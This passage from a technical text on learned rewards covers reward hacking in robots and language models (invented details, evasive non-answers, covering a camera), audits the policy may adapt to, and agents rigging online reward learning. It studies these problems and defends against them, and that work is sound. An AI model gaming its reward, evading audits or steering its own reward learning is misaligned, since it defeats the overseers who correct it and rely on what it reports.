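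In a simulated assembly task described in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model often gave a reward before the task was complete. The learned reward rose during training, but the robot never succeeded, so any check of whether it had completed the task would have exposed the problem.

The drawer failure requires a different test, because success has no peak at which to stop training. In runs from another starting policy, success had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points after 10, 20, 30 and 40 rounds of training, while wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points. Stopping earlier would have reduced both increases. The developer has to divide failures into kinds, compare their reward scores before training, and count each kind separately afterwards.

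The same reward can produce either pattern. Luo and colleagues also trained a policy that could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise, each leading to somewhat different movements. In one run with Robometer as the reward, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. Optimisation this strong makes the policy mostly produce the outcome with the very highest scores, even if another outcome has a similar average. Among 20,992 drawer attempts, 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures. Watching the highest-scoring attempts takes only a few minutes and can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to label.

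## Limiting the damage during policy training

A developer who expects the learned reward to be wrong somewhere can still train on it with safeguards. Those that need the fewest resources leave the reward frozen and limit how far the policy can exploit it. Others refit the reward as the policy changes, or collect a small number of trustworthy scores, which requires people or a better judge to be available during training.

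### Keeping the policy close to where it started

The KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy but doesn't correct the learned reward function's scores, so the policy can still exploit any scoring errors it can reach without moving far from the reference.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much exploitation remains under a typical penalty. Their policies and reward models had 1 to 2 billion parameters and came from three model families, but the reinforcement learning runs used only two of them, Qwen and Llama. The average score of two 8-billion-parameter reward models served as the gold reward. Because the researchers put all scores on one scale, they could calculate what they call the capture index:

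$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in learned reward}}.$$

An index of 0 means that all of the gain in learned reward is real, and 1 means that none of it is. After 600 training steps, the index was between 0.41 and 0.66 for the four pairings of policy and reward model. In one run it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at the end. The gold reward levelled off but hardly fell. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01 or 0.05, it ended at most 0.007 standard deviations below its peak, and in an exploratory run with a coefficient of 0.001 it ended 0.067 below.

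An average can stay stable while behaviour changes greatly. The researchers asked the policies about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, companies and other things. Policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. The Llama reward model gave high scores to responses that looked diligent, and policies trained against it learned to explain how to look up an answer. They left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. The KL penalty was the same in all these runs.

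Early stopping limits exploitation and also saves computation. In one run the gold reward peaked at step 370, so stopping there would have saved 38% of the steps. But finding the peak requires measuring the true reward. Wang and colleagues scored 500 answers every 10 steps, or 30,000 in all. People taking two minutes per answer would need 1,000 hours to score that many. Checking 200 answers every 100 steps would take them about 40 hours but would locate the peak less precisely.

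### Combining several reward models

Another approach is to fit several reward models and average their scores. Suppose each model's error on an answer has a standard deviation of 1, and any two models' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of the average of $k$ models then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}.$$

Five models reduce the error to 0.45 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.77 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of models can bring the error below 0.71. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for the trained policy. As the ensemble grows, the policy converges to the best policy under the models' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

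Reward models can share errors because they learned from the same comparisons. If the longer answer nearly always won, every model will tend to score length highly. Models can also share errors if they were built on the same pretrained network, because they start with the same internal representation of text and differ only in details such as the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data. When the comparisons don't determine how to score an unusual answer, these models are likely to extrapolate in similar ways.

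Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models that were pretrained separately generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and that both did better than a single reward model. Even the separately pretrained ensembles didn't remove reward hacking, because all their members made similar errors on some kinds of answer.

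Averaging can also leave bad behaviour with a fairly high score. Suppose three reward models score covering a camera lens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The average is 0.6, which still rewards covering the lens. A pessimistic score takes the lowest of the three, 0.1. Taking the lowest score is a practical substitute for the theoretical method that searches every reward function consistent with the data. It protects the policy only if at least one model gives the bad behaviour a low score.

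In experiments by Wang and colleagues, training a policy on the lower of two scores, one from a Qwen reward model and one from a Llama reward model, worked less well than training it on the Qwen score alone. Two other language models compared each trained policy's answers with those of the untrained policy. The policy trained on the lower score won 61.4% of these comparisons, while the one trained on the Qwen score alone won 66.6%. The two reward models had different pretraining but the same comparison data, and neither checked facts. Both scored answers that adopted a user's false suggestion about as highly as answers that didn't. The lower of two such scores contains no more information about accuracy than either score alone. A penalty on length also did worse than the Qwen score alone, with a win rate of 60.4%. The researchers ran the lower-score and length-penalty conditions only twice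 each.

Scoring answers with an ensemble of $k$ models takes $k$ times as much computation as scoring them with one. In the memory calculation for RLHF, each frozen reward model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes, so five would take 70. Generating answers and updating the policy still account for most of the computation. Pretraining each model separately takes far more computation, though a developer can avoid this by using existing models from different organisations. The developer can also average the models' weights into a single network, which needs no more computation or memory to run than one reward model.

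Collecting more comparisons can help more than adding models. In Wang and colleagues' best-of-64 tests across all three model families, reward models fitted to 5,000 pairs had an average capture index of 0.42. Quadrupling the data lowered the index to 0.25, and quadrupling it again lowered it to 0.17.

### Retraining the reward on new behaviour

A frozen reward is fitted without data on behaviour that appears only later in training. Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of this in their 2017 work on robots and Atari games. They normally collected comparisons throughout training, with more at the start, but for the test they fitted the reward only to comparisons collected at the beginning. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly. The early comparisons had captured only part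 of the true reward. Both schedules used about 5,500 artificial labels in the Atari tests, so the difference came from when the labels were collected. With human judges, collecting comparisons throughout training therefore takes no additional labels, but the judges must be available the whole time.

In language models, the equivalent is iterated RLHF. The developer collects comparisons of the current policy's answers, fits a reward model, trains the policy, and repeats. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of this process. Each round used 1,000 prompts with a pair of answers to each, labelled by a gold model with 7 billion parameters. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. They used a very weak KL penalty, which left plenty of room for over-optimisation, and ran nearly every configuration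 eight times. They varied three choices:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the new reward model | The latest 1,000 pairs, a mixed sample of the same size, or all pairs so far | Using all pairs worked best |
| Reward for policy training | The latest model, an average of all models' scores, the lowest score, or one model with averaged weights | With the small reward models, combining brought no significant gain over the latest model; with larger ones, the average and lowest scores improved substantially |
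| Starting point for the policy | The latest policy, a point between that policy's weights and its own starting weights, or the original policy | Returning to the original policy was the most robust |

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergences whichever data the reward model used, even if that was only the latest 1,000 pairs. Some of the improvement therefore came from comparing recent answers rather than from having more comparisons. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds. After four rounds, every configuration still showed some over-optimisation, with the learned and gold scores diverging when the policy moved far from the data.

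Continuing from the latest policy was risky. When such a policy over-optimised again in the second round, its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even with a newly fitted reward. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of randomness. A policy that nearly always gives the same kind of answer produces few alternatives that the new reward could reinforce. Returning to the original policy avoids this but discards the earlier policy training.

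Over four rounds, fitting each reward model to all the pairs collected so far means using 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 pairs, or 10,000 in total, compared with 4,000 if each model uses only the latest pairs. The difference matters little because fitting takes little compute. Training the policy four times takes most of the compute, and the judges must wait for each policy to finish training before they can compare its answers.

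### Refitting without new labels

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method intended to keep the reward up to date without new labels or full retraining. R2M gives the reward model the answer's text and the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that the policy computes while processing the answer. These numbers change as the policy changes. A small added module combines the hidden states with the reward model's own representation of the text.

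After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and treats the higher-scoring one as preferred. It then updates the added module and the final scoring layer, while the large network inside the reward model stays frozen. The loss combines the usual Bradley–Terry loss with a term that spreads out the scores of answers to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues report that this adds negligible overhead.

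R2M was tested with RLOO, a policy-training algorithm, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, corrected for answer length.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before policy training | 22.9% |
| Frozen reward model | 28.4% |
| Reward model with extra training beforehand | 30.5% |
| Updating only the final scoring layer | 31.0% |
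| R2M without the Bradley–Terry loss | 31.5% |
| R2M without the term that spreads scores | 32.3% |
| Full R2M | 34.5% |

The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. When the researchers replaced the hidden states with random noise, the win rate was only 25.4%, so the hidden states seem to help.

However, the new preference pairs come from the reward model's own scores. If the model scores a fluent but invented answer highest, R2M will treat that answer as preferred and may reinforce the error. Human labels on the same pair could correct it. Some of R2M's benefit may also come from faster learning, since spreading out the scores increases reward variance, which affects how quickly a policy improves. The win rates alone don't distinguish this effect from better resistance to over-optimisation.

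### Auditing a share of the answers

Wang and colleagues tested a way to use a trusted judge sparingly. In their experiment, most answers received the learned reward, but a random share $p$ received

$$\text{gold reward} - F \times \max(0,\ \text{excess} - \tau),$$

where the excess is the learned reward minus the gold reward and $F$ sets the size of the fine. The tolerance $\tau$ exempts ordinary disagreement, because 90% of the untrained policy's answers had an excess below it. The researchers kept $p \times F$ at 1, so that rare audits carried large fines and frequent audits carried small ones. They also tested a targeted version, which audited an answer whenever the Qwen reward model scored it much higher than the Llama one did.

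Each run produced 307,200 answers, from which we can work out the number of audits. The win rates are again against the untrained policy.

| Audits | Fine $F$ | Answers audited | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 66.6% |
| Random, 2% | 50 | 6,100 | 67.2% |
| Random, 5% | 0 | 15,400 | 68.0% |
| Random, 5% | 20 | 15,400 | about 71% |
| Random, 20% | 5 | 61,400 | 71.4% |
| Targeted, 8% on average | 20 | 25,200 | 73.1% |

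With the expected fine held constant, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones, probably in part because a rare large fine lets a few answers dominate an update. The fines themselves also seem to matter, since replacing the learned reward with the gold reward on 5% of answers, without a fine, achieved less than half as much as the same audits with fines.

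Targeted audits had the highest win rate but used more audits than planned. The researchers had set the threshold to audit 5% of answers, but the two reward models disagreed more as the policy changed. Random and targeted audits improved the win rate by about the same amount per audit. Slightly more answers than expected had a disagreement just below the threshold, which hints that the policy had adapted to the targeting rule. The estimated difference from random audits was 3.6 percentage points, but its interval ran from −0.2 to 7.6, so this could be due to chance.

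At two minutes per answer, people would need about 510 hours to audit 5% of the answers and about 2,050 hours to audit 20%. They would also have to score each answer on the same scale as the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons partly because people find it much harder to give consistent absolute scores. The experiment avoided this difficulty by using reward models as the trusted judge, so it does not show that human audits would work as well.

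### When the agent can steer what it learns

Refitting the reward during training creates a new risk if the agent can predict how its actions will affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The first answer determines the child's reward function, which is worth 10 if the answer is banker but 1 if it is doctor, because it is harder to do well as a doctor.

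Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. A child who wants the highest eventual reward asks the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer, and has chosen the easier goal by choosing whom to ask. Now suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either reward function. Asking her yields $10 - 1 = 9$ and asking the father yields 1, so the child still asks her. Yet under either the banker or the doctor reward function, asking the father would have given 1 more.

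To define the problem, Armstrong and colleagues let $h$ be the complete history of actions and observations, and $P(R \mid h)$ the probability that the learning process gives to reward function $R$ after that history. Averaging over the possible reward functions gives $\bar{R}_h = \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R$. The learning process is unriggable if the expected value

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi}\big[\bar{R}_h\big]$$

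is the same reward function for every policy $\pi$, from any point in the history onward. Otherwise it is riggable, because the agent can push the result towards a reward function it finds easier to satisfy.

A stronger condition is that the learning process is uninfluenceable. This means that the correct reward depends only on facts about the environment $\mu$, and the agent's observations merely help it work out which environment it is in:

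$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

If the parents always agree on a career but the child doesn't know which, asking either one gives the same answer, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the chance of hearing "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable, since the parents may disagree, and the child's choice of whom to ask then decides the career.

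An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss, and is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

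They also trained agents in a small grid world based on the career example. Each move lowers the reward by 0.1, the money is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. An agent that asks nobody gives each career a probability of one half. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary agent with one whose goal was fixed as whatever the mother would say if the agent went to her.

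| What the agent knows | What the ordinary agent does | Return it expects | Its true return | Return with the fixed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother to hear an answer it already knows, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Avoids both parents and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

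The fixed goal works because it refers to the answer that a set default policy would have produced, which the agent can't change by acting differently. Armstrong and colleagues compare this with telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could write its own note, but that wouldn't tell it what the other note would have contained. However, designers must specify the default policy, and terms such as "asking" and "parent", before the agent starts. The researchers also conclude that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

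Fitting the reward first and freezing it prevents this kind of steering, because the data are complete before the new policy acts. But freezing doesn't correct a wrong reward. A robot can still cover the camera, which changes the reward function's input but not the function itself. The developer also can no longer correct errors that appear later, such as those that led to endless volleys in Pong.

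Iterated RLHF falls between the two. Each round trains the policy on a frozen reward, so the score for an answer doesn't include any benefit from influencing the next round's labels. The grid-world agents, by contrast, were trained to maximise the reward they would end up with, and they learned to predict, among other things, the effect of asking a parent. A chatbot can still learn to mislead judges if misleading answers receive high scores. This behaviour comes from errors in the labels rather than a plan to change the reward, though a system that planned across rounds could both exploit those errors and try to change the reward.

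### Learning and acting in one policy

The opposing view is that separating learning from acting causes much of the trouble. According to *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, people saw many problems with the early proposal to infer human preferences from behaviour and then maximise them. To address some of them, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed what is now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward parameters $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability distribution over $\theta$ and updates it as it watches the human act. It does well only by helping the human, so it has a reason to learn what the human wants.

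Two-phase learning is a special case in which the human acts first and the robot then acts alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that even in this case, ordinary demonstrations can teach the robot poorly. In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$. The human can make two items in any combination, while the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

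Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1.00, so a human who simply does the task well makes two staples. If the robot assumes the human behaves this way and starts with all values of $\theta$ equally likely, it infers that $\theta$ lies between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It then makes 90 staples, worth $90 \times 0.51 = 45.9$ to the human. Making 50 of each would have been worth 50. A human who makes one of each gives up 0.02 but can show the robot that the two are almost equally valuable, which gains 4.1. Under the optimal pair of policies, the human sends this signal whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

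People can address this problem within the two-phase design by giving more instructive demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that such demonstrations clearly reduced regret in simulated navigation tasks with 500 random rewards. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) makes the stronger argument for a single policy that both learns and acts, which is that it can ask a question when the answer matters and act cautiously until then.

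For example, the drawer robot might find some old letters. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the owner wants them gone. Throwing away unwanted letters has a value of 1, throwing away wanted ones has a value of −100, and leaving them has a value of 0. If the robot can't ask, throwing the letters away has an expected value of $0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 100 = -4.05$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once learning is over, the best policy maximises the average of the rewards that remain possible, so a good two-phase robot is also cautious and leaves the letters. But a robot that can still learn can put the letters aside and ask when the owner comes home. If asking reduces the value by 0.1, this option is worth $0.95 - 0.1 = 0.85$.

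A two-phase robot could have asked about the letters before it started, but nobody knew they were there. Asking in advance about everything that might come up takes many unnecessary questions. If only 2 of 100 possible questions matter on a typical day, a robot that waits until a question matters asks just those two.

An assistance game also avoids the career problem if its model of the human is right. The parameters $\theta$ are fixed and known only to the human, and the robot's actions can reveal them but not change them, so learning is uninfluenceable. The model is wrong if people's preferences can change, or if the robot misreads what their actions reveal. A robot that takes an owner's polite silence as approval could become confident about the wrong reward and stop asking.

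### What a single policy costs to compute

In an assistance game, the robot has to plan over everything it might learn as well as everything that might happen. The known algorithms for general problems in which two cooperating agents have different information take time that grows doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that assistance games are easier, because the human's only private information is the reward parameter $\theta$. They reduce the game to a single-agent planning problem with $|\mathcal{S}| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of world states and $|\Theta|$ is the number of possible values of $\theta$. A thousand of each gives a million hidden states. The planner must also choose how the human should act for every value of $\theta$, so the problem can remain very hard. The reduction assumes that the human and robot can agree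 on their policies in advance, which real users won't do.

For years, researchers solved only small assistance games. *Human-AI Collaboration* calls these games "extremely intractable to solve" and explains that deep reinforcement learning struggles to learn preferences and coordination at the same time. According to *AssistanceZero*, earlier work used about ten or fewer possible reward parameters, in small grid worlds with goals such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* trains an assistant to help people build in Minecraft, with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. A neural network predicts the human's actions and the rewards, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan. In a study with human players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to complete a building.

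In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games in which the human and assistant interact repeatedly. In their model, the assistant sees the human's action and, after acting itself, the reward that the pair of actions earned, a number that an assistant for real users rarely receives. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove fundamental limits on learning optimal assistance in what they call the adaptive setting.

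Training on this scale also needs a simulated human, because no real person can respond to millions of practice interactions. The simulation must predict how people with different goals would act, and the assistant will inherit any mistakes in those predictions. The models of human choice used to fit a separate reward have the same problem, but here the model must also predict how people respond to the assistant.

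## Methods that skip the reward model

An assistance game merges learning and acting, but it needs a simulated human and a lot of planning. Direct methods avoid a separate reward model with less work. They train a policy or a value function directly on the same success examples, demonstrations or comparisons that the two-stage pipeline uses. The robot usually still has to practise when it learns from success examples or demonstrations, but a direct method that learns from comparisons can remove reinforcement learning altogether, which saves far more work.

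### Predicting success instead of rewarding it

An ordinary success classifier predicts whether the drawer is open now. In recursive classification of examples (RCE), Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier to predict whether the drawer will be open later if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy. The delay is $k$ steps with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$, which averages 99 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$. Let $F(s,a)$ be the probability that the task is done after this random delay.

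The classifier $C(s,a)$ learns to separate state-action pairs that lead to success from pairs drawn at random. With suitable weights on the two sets, the odds from an ideal classifier equal the probability of future success:

$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)} = F(s,a).$$

Nobody can train this classifier in the usual way, because the user supplies finished drawers, not earlier states and actions that led to them. Eysenbach and colleagues get round this with a recursion. The task is done either immediately or at some later step, so

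$$F(s_t,a_t) = (1-\gamma)\,p(\text{success} \mid s_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

This has the form of the Bellman equation, which in ordinary reinforcement learning sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next step. Here the probability of immediate success takes the place of the reward. It is unknown, but the success examples can stand in for it during training. Each update of the classifier uses two batches:

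1. For a success example $s^*$, the algorithm samples an action $a^*$ from the current policy and pushes $C(s^*,a^*)$ towards 1, with weight $1-\gamma$.
2. For a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, it samples the next action $a'$ and computes the odds $w = C(s',a')/(1-C(s',a'))$. It then pushes $C(s,a)$ towards $\gamma w/(1+\gamma w)$, with weight $1+\gamma w$.

If $\mathrm{CE}(C;y)$ is the cross-entropy loss for output $C$ and label $y$, the total is

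$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(C(s^*,a^*);\,1\big) + (1+\gamma w)\,\mathrm{CE}\Big(C(s,a);\,\frac{\gamma w}{1+\gamma w}\Big).$$

If the odds at the next step are 0.5 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the label for the current step is 0.33, which corresponds to odds of 0.495. High odds spread backwards from the success examples, shrinking by 1% per step, and the policy learns to choose actions with high odds. The algorithm leaves out the overall frequency of success, a constant that rescales the odds without changing which action is best.

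Eysenbach and colleagues prove that RCE converges when there are finitely many states and actions. The proof assumes that the user visited each state as often as it occurs in the robot's data, which is the usual way to resolve the ambiguity that success examples leave.

### What the experiments compared

Eysenbach and colleagues tested RCE on seven simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 success examples for each. The tasks were opening a drawer, pushing a puck, lifting an object, closing a box, moving an object between bins, opening a door and hammering a nail. Most of the competing methods learned a reward from the same examples. They included VICE, a more recent adversarial method called DAC, two methods that treat the robot's states as unlabelled, and frozen versions of some of these. RCE had the best returns on all seven and was the only method to make any progress on moving the object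 between bins or hammering the nail.

It also needed few examples. On the drawer task, one success example worked about as well as 200, and on the pushing task 20 were enough.

In three further tasks, the robot saw only images. All the methods made some progress at reaching for an object, even when its size differed from anything in the examples, but RCE learned faster. Only RCE made progress at clearing an object off a table. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that RCE learns faster because it "cuts out the middleman" by not learning a reward. As support, they note that SQIL, an imitation method that also learns no reward, was faster than the other baselines on the image tasks.

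However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the reward model. The researchers built the reward-learning baselines on DAC's code and RCE on a different code base. RCE also used $n$-step returns, in which the label for a state uses the prediction ten steps ahead as well as the next one. Removing these returns made RCE substantially worse on the drawer and pushing tasks. For the task of moving an object between bins, the researchers changed how RCE combined the outputs of two classifiers, which helped a lot. Their version of SQIL shared RCE's code but not its loss or its $n$-step returns, and it made progress on only the two easiest of the seven tasks. Since SQIL has no reward model either, these other choices matter a great deal. A fairer test would run a success classifier in RCE's code, with the same returns and tuning.

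RCE's classifier produces good policies, but its outputs are poorly calibrated, so a developer can't read them as probabilities of success. RCE and all the baselines failed on image versions of the seven main tasks. RCE also failed when the researchers replaced the success examples with random states from full expert demonstrations. This failure is expected, because most of those states show an unfinished task and the algorithm treats them all as successes.

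### Imitation with a constant reward

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, offer a closer comparison between learned and unlearned rewards. Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL) gives every recorded step of a demonstration a reward of 1 and every step the robot takes itself a reward of 0. An ordinary algorithm then learns the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action, using equal numbers of demonstrated and new steps in each batch. For a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the target is

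$$r + \gamma \log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s',a').$$

Suppose the gripper slips off the handle, which never happened in the demonstrations. Grasping the handle again earns no reward, but it leads back to a state that the demonstrations cover. The high value of that state raises the value of the action that reaches it, so the robot learns to recover. Behavioural cloning gives the robot no incentive to return to demonstrated states.

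As the robot improves, its own correct steps enter the data with a reward of 0, next to identical demonstrated steps with a reward of 1. Because each batch contains equal numbers of demonstrated steps and the robot's own steps, the average reward for behaving like the expert can't fall below one half. Reddy and colleagues still recommend stopping once the training loss has converged.

In one test, a car had to follow a track using only images. The researchers gave GAIL, the adversarial method that learns its reward, the same Q-learning algorithm as SQIL, so the two differed only in their rewards. They also tried starting the car at right angles to the track, a position absent from the demonstrations. The table gives average scores with standard errors over three runs:

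| Method | Start as in the demonstrations | Start at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −68 ± 4 | −21 ± 56 |
| Behavioural cloning | 698 ± 10 | −45 ± 18 |
| GAIL | −66 ± 8 | −97 ± 3 |
| SQIL | 704 ± 6 | 375 ± 19 |
| Expert | 704 ± 79 | 480 ± 11 |

The evidence that skipping the learned reward can help is better here than in the RCE experiments. But GAIL did no better than random actions from either start, so its classifier had failed to learn anything useful from the images. The result shows how fragile adversarial training can be, but it is weak evidence about learned rewards that work. In two simulated running tasks without images, SQIL and GAIL performed about equally well. On a lunar landing game, GAIL succeeded in 93% of attempts from the usual start and SQIL in 88%. From an unfamiliar start, SQIL succeeded in 89% and GAIL in 67%. Reddy and colleagues had not proved that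 unlimited demonstrations would be enough for SQIL to match the expert's behaviour.

### Replacing the inner loop with one function

SQIL fixes the reward in advance. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, keep the search over rewards that defines IRL but carry it out without a separate reward network. A value function $Q$ already determines a policy, since in maximum-entropy IRL the best policy picks actions in proportion to $\exp Q(s,a)$. It also determines a reward, because the Bellman equation can be solved backwards:

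$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a).$$

The game between a reward player and a policy player then becomes a single optimisation over $Q$:

$$\max_Q\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\phi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\big)\Big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

The first term raises the implied reward on the expert's steps, and the function $\phi$ stops it from growing without limit. The second term lowers the value of the starting states, which prevents $Q$ from rising everywhere. The earlier example of a single choice among three drawers has no next state, so if $\phi$ leaves its input unchanged, the objective is the log-likelihood of the recorded choices and gives the same answer as maximum-likelihood IRL. Garg and colleagues prove that the objective has a unique maximum when $Q$ can be any function,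 but this guarantee no longer holds exactly with a neural network. For continuous motor commands, the sum over actions is too hard to compute, so the algorithm has to train a separate policy network.

IQ-Learn takes about 15 lines of code on top of a standard algorithm, and the default settings worked well except for the entropy weight. Given one demonstration per task, it matched or came close to the expert on all five simulated movement tasks. The largest difference between IQ-Learn and GAIL was on the humanoid task, where IQ-Learn scored 5,227, GAIL 233 and the expert 5,313. On Atari games, IQ-Learn converged in about 300,000 steps, while GAIL was still close to random after a million.

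Swamy and colleagues object to this approach. A reward describes the goal, whereas a value function also depends on how the environment responds. If the drawer opens ten steps after the grasp, the grasp has a value of about 0.90. If the rail is stiff and opening takes 30 steps, the value falls to 0.74, although the owner wants the same thing. An algorithm that learns $Q$ and then subtracts neighbouring values to get a reward uses data to learn the environment's behaviour, then filters that information out. The subtraction can add errors, and demonstrations from two cabinets with different rails might yield two different rewards.

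Garg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between recovered and true rewards on one task, so the errors need not be large. But they concede that the recovered rewards depend on the environment, so they are hard to reuse elsewhere. The objection matters most to someone who wants the reward itself. For someone who only needs a policy for this cabinet, a value function that accounts for the stiff rail is useful, and most reinforcement learning algorithms would have to learn one anyway.

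### Direct preference optimisation

For language models, the answer to a prompt is a single choice with no further environment, so a similar inversion is simpler. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the closed-form optimum of the RLHF objective, in which the best policy reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

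$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is impossible to compute in practice, but it is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. When we subtract the reward of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one, $Z(x)$ cancels. If $\rho(y)$ stands for the ratio $\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the model becomes

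$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big).$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the comparisons. This is the usual loss for a reward model, except that the rewards are computed from the policy's log-probabilities.

The earlier example with three answers illustrates the inversion. The reference policy gave the answers probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, their rewards were 0, 1 and 2, and the best policy for $\beta = 1$ gave them probabilities of about 40%, 39% and 21%. Dividing the best policy's probabilities by the reference policy's and taking logarithms gives −0.56, 0.44 and 1.44. These are the original rewards minus 0.56, the logarithm of $Z(x)$.

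Write $\hat r(x,y)$ for the implicit reward $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. Each training step follows

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big].$$

The bracketed term makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the weight in front of it concentrates training on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. All implicit rewards start at zero, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. A pair that the policy ranks correctly by an implicit-reward gap of 2 has a weight of 0.12, and one that it ranks wrongly by the same gap has a weight of 0.88. Without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

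Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. When the task was writing positive film reviews, where the true reward was known, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. In direct comparisons between the two methods, people chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The researchers had barely tuned DPO's $\beta$. These were early results on small models. The survey by Liu and colleagues concludes that which approach does better depends on the data, the policy network and how wrong the assumptions are.

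### Comparing behaviour that takes many steps

DPO treats an answer as one choice, but a robot makes many choices in a clip, and each changes what it can do next. Contrastive preference learning extends learning without a reward model to such cases by changing the assumption about how people judge clips.

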